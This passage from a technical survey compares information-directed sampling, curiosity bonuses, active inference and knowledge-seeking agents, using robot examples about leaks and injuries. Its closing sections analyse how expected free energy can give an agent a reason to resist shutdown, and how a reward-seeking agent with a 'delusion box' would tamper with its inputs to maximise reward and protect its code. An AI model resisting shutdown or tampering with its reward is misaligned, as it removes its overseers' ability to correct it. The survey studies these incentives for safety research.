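| Bayes UCB | 22.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 116.7 |
| Knowledge gradient | 51.0 | 204.2 | 65.5 | 283.9 |

IDS lost far less than the limit of 107 allows. The same limit holds for Thompson sampling, so it does not explain why IDS did better. With Gaussian rewards, IDS had the lowest average loss in the table, though two tuned methods outside the table, which were adjusted to the problem or its length, did slightly better. Its bad runs were worse than those of Thompson sampling or Bayes UCB, which would matter if a bad run meant physical damage. With ten arms, IDS took about 11 milliseconds per decision, while Thompson sampling took 25 microseconds.

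### An action that is never the best

IDS has a much larger advantage when a poor action is informative. In one of Russo and Van Roy's examples, one of the actions numbered 1 to K gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. An additional action 0 gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning action. Its reward is at most 1/2, so it is never the optimal action, but that reward reveals θ exactly.

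With ten candidates, guessing one of them has an expected regret of 0.90 and yields 0.47 bits, for a ratio of 1.73. Action 0 has an expected regret of 0.85 and yields 3.32 bits, for a ratio of 0.22. IDS takes action 0 once and wins every round after that.

Thompson sampling never takes action 0, because it has zero probability of being the best action. Optimistic methods never take it either, since any untried candidate might give a reward of 1. Both eliminate candidates one at a time, making 4.5 wrong guesses on average. With 1,000 candidates they make about 500, while IDS still loses less than 1 in reward.

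Reading the gas sensor at the door is an action of this kind. If a reading takes up a turn, a robot that already knew whether there was a leak would never take one, so neither Thompson sampling nor an optimistic method would ever take one. The same is true of asking a person for advice. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a version of IDS for language-model agents, in which one model scores each action's expected regret and another scores its information gain. Such an agent could choose to ask a question, but the limit on regret would no longer apply automatically, because that limit assumes the scores are calculated correctly.

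Giving up reward for information makes more sense when only the final decision counts. In an example from *Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design* (2026), choosing one step for information gain alone led to a regret of 1.19 at that step but only 0.03 at the end. Minimising immediate regret led to 0.54 at that step and 0.24 at the end. Information-directed sampling (IDS) led to 0.65 and 0.05, close to the lower regret in both cases.

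### When the prior is wrong

IDS estimates both regret and information from the agent's posterior, and its guarantee is an average over problems drawn from the agent's prior. If the prior is badly wrong, neither these estimates nor the guarantee means much.

Neu, Papini and Schwartz (2024), in *Optimistic Information-Directed Sampling*, replaced the posterior with an "optimistic posterior". They measured losses instead of rewards, and after each observation they updated the weight of every hypothesis θ as follows:

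new weight ∝ old weight × (likelihood under θ)^η × exp( −β × lowest possible loss under θ )

With η equal to 1 and β equal to 0, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. A small positive β, of order 1/√T in the worst case, favours hypotheses under which the agent could do well. Suppose two hypotheses predict the data equally well, but the lowest possible loss is 0.2 under the first and 0.6 under the second. If β is 1/√1,000, the first hypothesis gains about 1.3% in relative weight each round and has 3.5 times the weight of the second after 100 rounds. This keeps the agent from giving up too early on a hypothesis that would allow a low loss if true. The resulting guarantees hold whichever hypothesis is true, rather than only on average over a prior.

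Schwartz, Flynn and Neu (2025), in *Sparse Optimistic Information Directed Sampling*, extended this to problems in which rewards depend on only s of d features. Existing methods mostly suited either long runs, with regret growing as √(sdT), or short ones, with regret growing as (sT)^(2/3). With 10,000 features, two of which matter, and 1,000 rounds, the long-run rate gives about 4,500 and the short-run rate about 160, ignoring constants and logarithms. An earlier Bayesian version of IDS achieved the better of the two rates, but only on average over its prior. Schwartz and colleagues proved that their version achieves it whichever features matter, provided the agent knows s and the best action also involves only a few features.

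Both methods still assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. They reduce the harm from badly chosen weights, but if the gas sensor is broken and no hypothesis allows for that, they do no better than ordinary IDS.

### An information bonus in deep reinforcement learning

A simpler way to trade reward against information is to add them, with a weight on the information. Active inference also adds the two, in a quantity called expected free energy. Russo and Van Roy had warned about adding them when the information concerns the whole model. Their example is a shop that can display any selection of its n products. A customer buys whichever displayed product they like best. Their favourite of the n products is worth 1 to them, their second choice 1/2, their third 1/3, and so on. The best policy is to always display everything.

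An agent whose objective also includes learning the customer's full ranking would display everything once and then withdraw the favourite to find out the second choice. With 100 products and a weight of 0.2 per nat, it would keep withdrawing favourites until the tenth round, losing about 7.1 in total. IDS would lose nothing, because the ranking doesn't affect what it should display.

MaxInfoRL, the method of Sukhija and colleagues, uses a sum of this type and adjusts the weight during training. It builds on algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied. In each state s, the agent's policy π favours actions a with a high value of

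Q(s, a) − α₁ log π(a | s) + α₂ I(s, a)

Q is the expected long-term return, the middle term rewards variety, and I is the information bonus estimated from an ensemble. Sukhija and colleagues set α₂ by comparing the current policy with a slowly updated copy of it. If the current policy collects less information than the copy would, α₂ rises, and if it collects more, α₂ falls. The designer need not pick a weight for each task. But the comparison is only with the agent's own recent behaviour, so α₂ does not depend on how dangerous the information is to collect.

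Sukhija and colleagues tested the method in simulation, with five runs per task, on standard control problems that included a humanoid with 67 state variables and 21 action variables. The SAC version of MaxInfoRL matched or beat plain SAC and four other baselines on every task in the main comparison. On a separate benchmark with a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid robot, it did better than SAC overall but learned to stand slightly later. They also reported higher scores than any earlier model-free method on three humanoid tasks controlled from camera images. The limit on regret applies only to bandits, and training the ensemble adds computation.

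Sukhija and colleagues added a penalty for large actions to three tasks, including swinging up a pendulum. SAC struggled on the other two because an agent can settle for avoiding the penalty by doing nothing. MaxInfoRL did best, and effectively solved the pendulum task within 10,000 steps. It succeeded because its information bonus made it worthwhile to incur penalties at first. That is desirable when the penalty is for using energy, but if the penalty represented damage, the same bonus would encourage the agent to cause damage.

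In *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026) split the disagreement bonus into separately weighted parts for vision, touch and the robot's internal state. They did this because an arm waving in empty space can produce plenty of disagreement in an ensemble without teaching the robot to handle anything. In a simulation with a gripper, one object and no task reward, agents with a weight on touch spent more of their time grasping, while those without one rarely engaged with the object. With four objects, agents with a weight only on touch concentrated on roughly one, and agents with weights on touch and vision concentrated on roughly two.

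Iten and colleagues also used the bonus to steer a pretrained robot model on eight simulated tasks, with ten runs each. Versions with a touch bonus usually did best, but the bonus could distract the robot where the pretrained model already explored enough. Weighting touch sends the robot to places where it can learn to grasp but can also break things. They warn that curiosity about contact does not itself keep contact forces safe, and they tested neither physical robots nor fragile objects.

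### Can regret account for harm?

An injury counts toward regret as lost reward, which later gains can offset. Suppose a warehouse robot can carry loads slowly, which is safe and earns 0.5 a round, or fast. There is a 90% chance that the fast speed is harmless and earns 1 a round. Otherwise, it injures a worker on every trip, and the designer has set the penalty for an injury at 1,000. One fast trip would reveal whether the fast speed is harmful.

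Moving slowly has an expected regret of 0.45 a round and teaches the robot nothing. A fast trip is worth 99.6 less than a slow one on average. When the safe action is uninformative, the information ratio is smallest if the robot takes the dangerous action with probability

q = (expected regret of safe action) / (extra expected regret of dangerous action)

or 1 if that fraction is larger than 1. Here q is 0.45/99.6, so IDS would try the fast speed about once in 221 rounds. That is also how long an expected gain of 0.45 a round takes to repay 99.6. At a price of 1 million per injury, it would try about once in 222,000 rounds. No finite price brings the probability to zero, so a robot that runs for long enough will make the trip, and one such robot in ten will injure someone.

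Thompson sampling is much worse here. It would choose the fast speed in the first round with probability 90%, however much reward it could lose, because that is the probability that the fast speed is best. With the optimistic posterior, each uneventful slow round would also wrongly raise the probability that the fast speed is harmless.

IDS behaves far better if it has a safe way to get the information. Suppose the robot could drive fast past a dummy, earning nothing that round. This test would provide the same information as the dangerous trip with much lower expected regret, so IDS would never experiment on the worker. It would run the dummy test in the first round with probability 90%. Thompson sampling would never run the test, because it is never the best action.

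The limit on total regret is not very reassuring either. It applies to rewards in a range of width 1. For a range of width L, it is L times larger, or 107 × L for the ten-armed bandit. If one injury reduces the reward by L, the guarantee therefore allows 107 injuries in 1,000 rounds. A bandit also offers the same choices after every outcome, so it does not model a robot that has destroyed itself.

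A hard constraint would forbid the fast trip until the robot had good evidence that the trip was safe. Very little work seems to build such constraints into IDS. *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (2020) does use constraints, but they make sure the agent collects enough information and don't limit harm. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) probably comes closest. Its method gathers information about both safety and the best setting while testing only settings already classified as safe.

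Researchers have done more work on adding safety constraints to the rival methods, mainly when rewards and safety limits are linear functions of the action. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) describes an optimistic agent that first chooses at random from a small set of safe actions, then gradually enlarges that set. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) proves that a version of Thompson sampling can respect a safety limit in every round while its regret grows no faster than the best rate proven without the limit. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) reduces the computation such methods need.

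IDS could in principle minimise its ratio over certified actions alone, but the proof would need changes. If the warehouse robot may only move slowly and has no dummy, its regret is 0.45 a round and its information gain is zero. The ratio is then infinite, so the proof gives no finite limit on regret. One remedy is to measure regret against the best safe action, as Sridharan and Yoo do for a general class of problems in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024). Their limit on regret includes a separate measure of how hard it is to learn safely, and they proved that some such term is unavoidable. A constrained IDS would have to value information about which actions are safe as well as information about which action is best.

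## What does active inference add?

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that Karl Friston and other neuroscientists developed to explain how brains work. Engineers now use it to build robots and software agents. It starts from Friston's free energy principle, which describes everything an organism does as minimising a single quantity. The designer of an active inference agent gives it a probability distribution over observations instead of a separate reward, with higher probabilities for the observations it should prefer. The agent then chooses actions with a low *expected free energy*.

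Supporters of active inference think the information term in expected free energy follows from a deeper principle, whereas in MaxInfoRL and most other methods the designer adds such a term. If they are right, the theory might also determine how much weight the term should get.

### One score for goals and information

Let q(s | a) be the agent's prediction of the hidden state s after action a, q(s | y, a) its posterior after observing y, and p̃(y) the preferred probability of y. The expected free energy of one step is

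G(a) = E[ ln q(s | a) − ln p̃(y, s) ]

E is an average over the states and observations the agent predicts, and in the usual version p̃(y, s) is p̃(y) × q(s | y, a). Substituting this and collecting terms gives

G(a) = −E[ ln p̃(y) ] − E[ ln q(s | y, a) − ln q(s | a) ]

The first part of G is a preference term, which is high when the agent expects observations that are improbable under its preferences. The second is the expected information gain, which is subtracted. By minimising G, the agent therefore seeks preferred observations and informative ones.

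By the symmetry of mutual information, the information gain also equals H(y | a) − E[ H(y | s) ]. Combining H(y | a) with the preference cost gives a KL divergence, and with it the second standard form:

G(a) = KL( q(y | a) ‖ p̃(y) ) + E[ H(y | s) ]

The literature calls these two terms risk and ambiguity. Risk here means the mismatch between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers, not danger. Ambiguity is the noise in the observations.

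Suppose the robot at the door has a 50% prior on a leak and can either read its gas sensor or take the detour. The detour produces one predictable observation, progress, and no information about the leak. The table gives the score of each action in nats under two sets of preferences. In the first, the preferred probabilities are 50% for progress and 25% for each sensor reading. In the second, they are 36% for progress and 32% for each reading.

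| Preference for progress | Action | Preference cost | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Read sensor | 1.39 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| 50% | Take detour | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 36% | Read sensor | 1.14 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 36% | Take detour | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |

With the stronger preference for progress the robot takes the detour, and with the weaker one it reads the sensor.

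The preferences therefore also set how much information is worth relative to reward. If the designer makes p̃(y) proportional to exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is an ordinary reward, then one nat of information is worth β units of reward. If progress earns 1 unit more than reading the sensor, the robot reads it only when β exceeds about 5.2. Papers on active inference often call 1/β the precision.

### Does the information term follow from free energy?

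Statisticians use variational free energy to approximate Bayesian updating when the exact calculation is too hard. For an observation y and approximate beliefs q(s), it is

F = E[ ln q(s) − ln p(y, s) ]

F is never less than the surprise, −ln p(y), and is closest to it when q is the true posterior. The usual argument for expected free energy is that an agent that minimises F now should also expect to choose actions that minimise F later. Since the agent has not yet seen the later observations, it has to minimise an expected value.

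Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accepted that an agent might minimise free energy in the future but denied that G is the quantity it would then minimise. Extending F to a future observation gives

free energy of the future = E[ ln q(s | y, a) − ln p̃(y, s) ]

The free energy of the future uses the posterior where the expected free energy G uses the prediction q(s | a). G therefore equals the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues concluded that the information term in G is "present by construction".

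They also argued that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, because one way of splitting it contains the information gain with a plus sign. Whether it does depends on how the designer specifies preferences. In the door example, where preferences concern observations alone, the posterior cancels out and only the preference cost remains, which is 1.39 for the sensor. The objective then neither rewards nor penalizes information. The example also illustrates their point about bounds. Variational free energy lies above the surprise, so reducing it brings it closer to the surprise. G for the sensor is 1.19, already below the expected surprise of 1.39, so reducing it further by seeking information widens the gap.

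Millidge and colleagues proposed minimising the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it desires. This objective keeps the information term but also rewards ambiguity, which they describe as a further drive to explore. Together, the two terms reward the whole entropy of the observation, including noise. If the robot liked each result of the coin-flipping screen as much as each sensor reading, it would rank the screen and the gas sensor equally under this objective, but would still prefer the sensor under expected free energy.

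Defenders of the theory have responded by changing the agent's model. Nuijten and van de Laar (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, add factors called epistemic priors, which favour informative actions and states. They show that the ordinary variational free energy of the enlarged model equals the expected free energy of the agent's plans plus a complexity term. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) explains that the epistemic priors are functions of the agent's own beliefs. This makes the approach awkwardly circular, because the agent needs the priors to work out those beliefs.

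Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, deal with the circularity by rewriting the priors as explicit entropy terms, but they found that these terms are not enough for proper planning. An agent that plans by assuming success and then inferring what it must have done also infers whatever luck it needed. A robot that assumes it crossed the room safely will infer that there was no leak. Nuijten and colleagues therefore add a correction from earlier work by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues that penalises plans relying on luck. In three small grid worlds, the full method did better than versions without either the correction or the epistemic terms.

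These results show that expected free energy can be written as variational free energy, but only for a model whose priors are chosen to produce the information term. Nuijten and colleagues say that everything specific to active inference lies in the choice of entropy terms. So a milder form of the objection by Millidge and colleagues still holds, which is that the designer chooses whether the agent seeks information. This matters little to an engineer who finds the objective useful, but it removes one reason to think that the theory weights information correctly.

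### Does the term improve decisions?

Another defence of the objective is that it leads to good decisions, whatever its origin. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) states that expected free energy underlies behaviour that is Bayes-optimal by the standards of both decision theory and experimental design. But these standards can conflict, as when the most informative reading at the door did not improve the robot's choice.

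*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) takes the objective as given and examines how much reward an agent would lose by using it. A Bayes-optimal agent in a POMDP needs no bonus for information, because its plans already account for how observations will update its beliefs and improve its decisions. The standard active inference agent plans a sequence of actions as if it would learn nothing along the way. Without an information term, a robot that planned this way would never stop at the door to read the sensor, because its plan would not allow the reading to change its later actions. The information term partly compensates for this omission.

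Wei proved an upper limit on the reward lost by an agent that plans this way, and the limit is lower with the information term than without it. The term lowers the part of the limit that depends on information by a fraction (1 − γ)/(γR), where R is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor, by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. With γ at 0.99 and R at 1, that is about 1%. Both limits are for the worst case, so the lower one does not prove that the agent with the information term actually loses less.

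The conditions are also demanding. The agent must already know how its world works and be uncertain only about the current state. Every step must provide at least 2 nats (2.9 bits) of information, but a gas sensor with two possible readings provides at most 1 bit. Wei further assumes that, by one measure of error along the optimal path, the agent with the information term does no worse than the agent without it.

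Sophisticated inference, a newer version of active inference, does plan for future belief updates. It still includes the information term, so it counts information once for the decisions it will improve and again for its own sake. Wei points out that an agent using this method may neglect its task in order to gather information, unless the designer makes the rewards large enough to prevent it.

### When the term discourages exploration

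Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, built an active inference agent from neural networks one component at a time. The agent had to drag a shape in an image to the bottom left corner if it was a square and to the bottom right if it was an ellipse or a heart. They trained each agent for 500,000 iterations and compared several versions of expected free energy and three rules for selecting actions. Among agents with a learned model, only those that maximised reward alone solved the task.

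In Champion and colleagues' experiments, the agent that minimised their main version of expected free energy almost always chose "down". It became expert at predicting the effects of that action but collected too little data about the others. In another experiment, the team trained agents on reward alone for 200,000 iterations and then introduced the information term. Even at 1% of its full weight, the term sharply reduced the agents' reward.

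Much of this failure probably comes from a reversed sign. In the standard formula, the agent subtracts the divergence between its prediction and its later belief, so it seeks observations that will change its beliefs. In Champion and colleagues' approximation for neural networks, the agent adds a similar divergence, so it seeks states it can already predict. They also tried a variant that subtracts the fall in entropy, which has the usual sign, but it didn't solve the task either, and its training broke down numerically in one experiment.

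They then found a subtler problem in small examples where they could calculate every probability exactly. The information term works as intended only if the agent uses the same prior to predict observations and to compute its posterior. Suppose the robot plans with a 50% chance of a leak, but the software that interprets its sensor assumes 10%. The formula then values the reading at about −0.19 nats instead of +0.19, which gives the robot a reason to avoid using the sensor. These experiments show how easily an approximation can reverse the information term's effect. They don't count against the idea of rewarding expected information gain, because its true value can never be negative.

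### How much curiosity is enough?

Two theoretical papers from 2026 ask what weight on information guarantees good results. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, study an agent that chooses experiments x one after another. In each round it maximises

β × I(x) − E[ h(y) ]

Here I(x) is the expected information gain about an unknown s, h(y) is the agent's estimate of the cost of outcome y, which is never negative, and β is the weight on curiosity. Their central condition is that in every round

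β ≥ min over x of ( E[ h(y) ] / I(x) )

In other words, there must be at least one experiment whose information, at the price β, is worth its expected cost.

The proof resembles that of the regret bound for information-directed sampling. If any experiment scores at least zero, the one the agent chooses does too, so its expected cost is at most β times its information, where β is the largest weight the agent used. The total information cannot exceed H₀, the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about s, so the total expected cost is at most β × H₀.

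To turn this into a guarantee about learning, Li and colleagues need wrong hypotheses to predict higher costs than the true one, by at least A on average. The agent can then bring its total probability on wrong hypotheses down to ε within

T = β × H₀ / (A × ε)

rounds. With ten equally likely hypotheses, β at 2, A at 0.5 and ε at 5%, T is about 184. The proof actually limits the average error over the run, so it guarantees this accuracy at some round and not necessarily at the last.

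The condition on A excludes the cases that matter most for safety. If there is a leak, the wrong hypothesis is that the room is safe, and it predicts a lower cost for entering, so A is negative and the guarantee does not apply. Reading the sensor costs the same under both hypotheses, so A is zero and T is infinite. The theorem therefore covers only agents that overestimate the cost of their actions. In a small simulated test by Li and colleagues, learning stalled when A was negative.

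Their other theorem concerns regret when the agent models an unknown function with a Gaussian process. Up to constants and logarithms, total regret over T rounds is at most

β × ρ + L × √( T × ρ ) + ΣB

ρ is the most information that T observations could provide, L measures how sharply the true cost can change with the outcome, and ΣB adds up the largest errors in the agent's cost estimate over all rounds. If that estimate is always wrong by up to 0.1, the last term alone allows a regret of 100 over 1,000 rounds. In an experiment on allocating energy in a power grid, Li and colleagues found that a constant error did make regret grow roughly in proportion to time.

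Too much curiosity was also harmful. In a test on a simple one-dimensional function, a smaller β gave lower regret as long as it was large enough to satisfy the condition. However, the required β can change from round to round. If every experiment has some unavoidable cost, the ratio of cost to information rises as the agent runs out of things to learn, and β must rise with it. This also raises the upper bound on regret, which depends on the largest β.

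### Why raw information gain shrinks too fast

Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) note in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* that the core theory of active inference does not specify β, and they prove that no fixed value works for an important class of problems. Their agents act in a finite-state MDP with short episodes and have to learn its transition probabilities. The information bonus is the expected information gain about those probabilities.

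As the number of visits N to a state and action grows, this gain shrinks as 1/N, faster than the error in the agent's estimate of the action's value, which shrinks as 1/√N. Methods with proven limits on regret use a bonus at least as large as the likely error, so that bad luck doesn't make the agent abandon a good action. The table compares the two rates and applies them to the earlier coin of unknown bias, after half its tosses came up heads.

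| Visits N | 1/N | 1/√N | Information in the next toss | Typical error in the estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.005 nats | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.00005 nats | 0.005 |

Up to constant factors, the needed bonus is ten times the information gain at 100 visits and a hundred times at 10,000. A β chosen to suit 100 visits would therefore be ten times too small at 10,000.

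An agent that always picks the highest-scoring action can permanently abandon the best action if its first few results are poor, because the agent then underestimates it and the bonus is too small to make up the difference. For any fixed β, Kandemir and Çelikok construct a problem with four states, two actions and two-step episodes in which this happens with a probability of at least 1/24. The agent's expected regret therefore grows linearly with the number of episodes.

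The standard active inference agent has linear regret for a different reason. It samples actions at random, giving higher probabilities to those with better scores. At a fixed precision, the probability of a bad action never falls to zero, so the agent keeps making the same mistakes at a steady rate. The noisy-TV problem also returns when the agent can see the state, because its information term about the current state then equals the entropy of the state it predicts.

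Taking the square root of the information gain fixes this. At 100 and 10,000 visits, the square root of 1/N is 0.1 and 0.01, which is exactly the required rate. The square root is justified by the same kind of inequality as Tuisov's limit on the value of an observation, L × √(I/2). Kandemir and Çelikok multiply the square root by the range of possible future values and a logarithmic safety margin, then add a smaller correction. They call the resulting agent calibrated AIF (for active inference). It always takes the highest-scoring action, and its regret grows only as the square root of the number of steps.

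This makes the information bonus safe to use but not better than the alternatives. Bayes-UCBVI, a leading optimistic method, uses a bonus fitted to the rewards the agent is pursuing. The upper limit on regret for calibrated AIF is larger than the one for Bayes-UCBVI by a factor of √Γ, where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. If Γ is nine, the limit is three times as large. Kandemir and Çelikok therefore found no advantage in seeking information when the reward is fixed.

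The advantage comes when someone chooses the agent's goals after looking at its data. Suppose an agent has tried an action with many possible results 100 times, and one rare result came up unusually often by chance. If the agent is then given that result as its goal, it will overestimate its chance of success, because the goal was selected for an error in the data. Other goals chosen this way can make it underestimate a good action and abandon it. Bayes-UCBVI's bonus is reliable for any goal fixed in advance, but not for every goal at once. Against an adversary that chooses goals from the agent's data, Bayes-UCBVI's regret can grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes.

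Information about the transition probabilities does not depend on the goal, so a calibrated bonus protects the agent whichever goal comes next. This holds both for agents that set their own goals from experience and for agents facing an adversary. On some problems with S states, this protection raises regret by a factor of about √S compared with a fixed goal, and no agent that ignores the information in its past goals can avoid the increase. An older method, which puts a margin of error around the whole set of transition probabilities, gives the same kind of protection, so the calibrated bonus improves only on methods whose bonuses are fitted to one goal.

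The two papers are consistent with each other. Li and colleagues assume that β is large enough in every round, while Kandemir and Çelikok's negative results concern weights fixed in advance. For an uncalibrated bonus, Kandemir and Çelikok show that β generally has to grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of episodes. The settings also differ, because Li and colleagues' regret theorem covers problems where the agent's actions don't change the state, whereas in an MDP an early action affects which choices the agent has later.

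Neither setting includes a trap, because Li and colleagues' agent can run the same experiments after every outcome, and Kandemir and Çelikok's agent starts again after each episode.

### Can it make AI safe?

Some researchers have proposed active inference as a basis for safe AI, partly because it keeps an agent's beliefs separate from its preferences. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa and colleagues, 2024) sets out a roadmap in which an agent would learn a model of the world that included other agents and what they want, then act cautiously to avoid making them worse off. The paper illustrates this with a mathematical sketch of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The sketch expresses what such an agent should minimise, but does not establish that a machine could learn people's preferences accurately enough to do so.

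Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, proposes a system of language-model agents that write their beliefs and preferences in ordinary language so that people can inspect them. Safety constraints would pass down through a hierarchy of agents, and resource limits would restrict what each agent could do. The paper proposes testing these safety properties in future work, using a set of abstract puzzles. Inspection would help only if the written beliefs determined what the system did.

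One reason for caution is that an agent that minimises expected free energy (G) tries to match a preferred distribution of outcomes. Suppose a designer gives an explosion a preferred probability of 1% to discourage it. The robot can take a detour that never leads to an explosion, or enter a room with a 1% chance of a leak that would cause one. Entering has a preference penalty of 0.056 nats, but learning whether there is a leak is worth 0.056 nats, so G is zero. The detour has a penalty of 0.010 nats and provides no information, so G is 0.010 nats. The robot therefore prefers to enter, and would do so for any chance of a leak from 1% up to about 2.7%.

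Setting the preferred probability of an explosion to zero would prevent this, since any action that might cause one would have an infinite penalty. But if the robot could not completely rule out an explosion for any action, every action would have an infinite penalty and the formula could not rank them. The robot would also need a correct model of what causes explosions.

Li and colleagues tested something closer to an ordinary safety limit. Their agent had to learn about a chemical plume from sensors that saturate above a certain concentration, and it received a penalty of 1 for each reading over that limit. The penalty discourages violations but does not forbid them. With β at 2, the agent would accept a violation that was sure to happen in exchange for an extra half a nat of information. Li and colleagues warn against treating their guarantees as "blanket safety assurances".

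Minimising expected free energy arguably also formalises instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to seek the same means, such as resources, control and continued operation. More control over its surroundings usually lowers an agent's risk by letting it match its preferred distribution of outcomes more closely, whatever that distribution is. An agent with no preference between outcomes would still value information, so it would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could then observe nothing more.

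An agent's preferences can lead it to resist shutdown or to accept it. If being switched off has a preferred probability of 1%, accepting a certain shutdown carries a penalty of 4.6 nats, compared with 0.01 for preventing it. A designer could reverse this by giving a high preferred probability to complying with shutdown requests. The argument identifies an incentive in the formula and does not prove that every such agent will seek power. But nothing in the objective removes the incentive, so the safety of an active inference agent depends on the designer specifying the right preferences and the agent having an accurate model.

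## Would an agent that wanted only knowledge be safe?

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes an agent that, unlike most active inference agents, wants only to find out how the world works. The proposal builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Unlike the knowledge-seeking agent, it needs someone to set its tasks through rewards. It can also settle into poor behaviour because it explores too little.

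Orseau and co-workers found good support for the idea that knowledge is a safer goal than reward because it is harder to fake. However, their results are about dangers to the agent's learning, not to people.

### Two versions of the agent

The original version assumes a deterministic world. The agent starts with a list of programs, any of which could be its environment, and gives each a prior weight. It discards a program as soon as an observation contradicts it. In the form used by Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the agent's utility after a history h of actions and observations is

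u(h) = −ρ(h)

where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the programs that still fit. If a door is locked in half of the possible worlds, by weight, then trying the handle cuts ρ from 1 to 0.5 whatever the result. The agent counts only its utility a fixed number of steps ahead, so it will accept learning slowly at first if it will know more by then. For certain rules about how far ahead the agent looks, Orseau proved that it eventually does as well as an agent that knew its environment from the start.

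This version fails in random worlds, where it mistakes noise for knowledge, as the Square agent did beside the noisy tile in Aslanides's maze. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore defined KL-KSA, which seeks expected information gain. Leike and Hutter give its value function for an agent that lives until step m. Rearranged, it is

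V(π | h) = Σ w(ν | h) × KL( ν ‖ ξ )

Here π is a policy, w(ν | h) is the posterior weight of environment ν, and the sum runs over every environment on the list. The KL term measures how much ν's prediction of everything the agent would observe up to step m under π differs from the prediction of ξ, the weighted mixture of all the environments. A policy therefore has a high value if the environments predict different observations under it. For one reading of the gas sensor at a 50% prior, V is 0.28 bits, as before.

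### What it learns and what it avoids

A Bayesian agent normally learns to predict only the results of the actions it takes. If AIXI decides early on that a door is not worth opening, it may stay wrong forever about the room behind the door. Orseau and colleagues proved that KL-KSA also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take.

The reason is visible in the value function. No term in the sum can be negative, so the term for the true environment μ cannot exceed the total. Dividing by the weight of μ gives

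KL( μ ‖ ξ ) ≤ V(π | h) / w(μ | h)

The left side is the error in the agent's predictions about policy π. If the list of environments is finite, the total information the agent can expect to gain is at most the entropy of its prior, so the value of its best policy falls towards zero as it learns. No other policy is worth more, so the agent's predictions must become accurate for every policy. If the best policy is worth 0.001 bits and the true environment has a weight of 10%, no policy's predictions can be off by more than 0.01 bits.

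The result holds for any countable list of environments that includes the true environment, μ, and any prior that gives μ a weight above zero. Under these conditions, the weight of μ does not tend to zero as evidence comes in. The predictions also extend only to the agent's planning horizon.

Orseau and colleagues also showed that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. An agent in a trap where its actions make no difference has nothing more to learn, so by falling in it loses all the information it would otherwise have gained. Suppose the robot at the door has 100 steps left and could learn 20 bits in the rest of the building, at one bit per step. Going through the door would settle whether there is a leak, which would give it 1 bit at a 50% prior, but half the time the robot would be destroyed. If it goes through the door first, it can expect to learn 1 + 20/2 = 11 bits.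 If it explores the rest of the building first, it can expect to learn 20 + 1 = 21 bits.

The robot therefore leaves the door until last, avoiding the trap only while it has something else to learn. It then goes in, because staying out would leave it with only 20 bits. This also explains how both theorems can hold. When entering a room is the only way to find out what is in it, an agent cannot both stay out forever and learn what would happen inside.

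Avoiding a trap also depends on how far ahead the agent plans and whether it already suspects the trap. A robot that planned only one step would value 1 bit from the door the same as 1 bit from anywhere else. If none of the agent's hypotheses includes a leak, it expects no loss from entering.

A standard correction to an agent's probabilities can also make it ignore the risk that the world will end. Some programs on the list may stop producing observations, so the probabilities of their observations add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter give an example with two possible worlds and two actions. One action lets the world continue only 10% of the time, but then reveals which world it is. The other lets it continue half the time and reveals nothing. An agent that seeks entropy using the raw probabilities scores the informative action at 0.43 and the uninformative one at 0.50. Rescaling the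 probabilities to add up to 1 changes these scores to 1 and 0, so the agent now prefers the informative action, as it should if knowledge is all that matters. But rescaling also makes the agent plan as if the world were certain to continue, so it accepts a 90% chance that the world ends.

Reward-seeking agents can use the same measure to guide exploration, as in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). However, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that these agents do not avoid traps the way KL-KSA does.

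### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau considered a different failure, in which an agent interferes with its own inputs. Their delusion box sits between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, which can replace the inputs from the world with anything the agent likes. The box represents the many ways a capable machine could tamper with its sensors or its reward. Ring and Orseau assumed that each agent had explored enough to be fairly sure the box existed, then asked what four kinds of agent would do with it.

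| Agent seeks | With the box | If its code can also be altered |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Sets its reward to the maximum | Does the same and protects its code |
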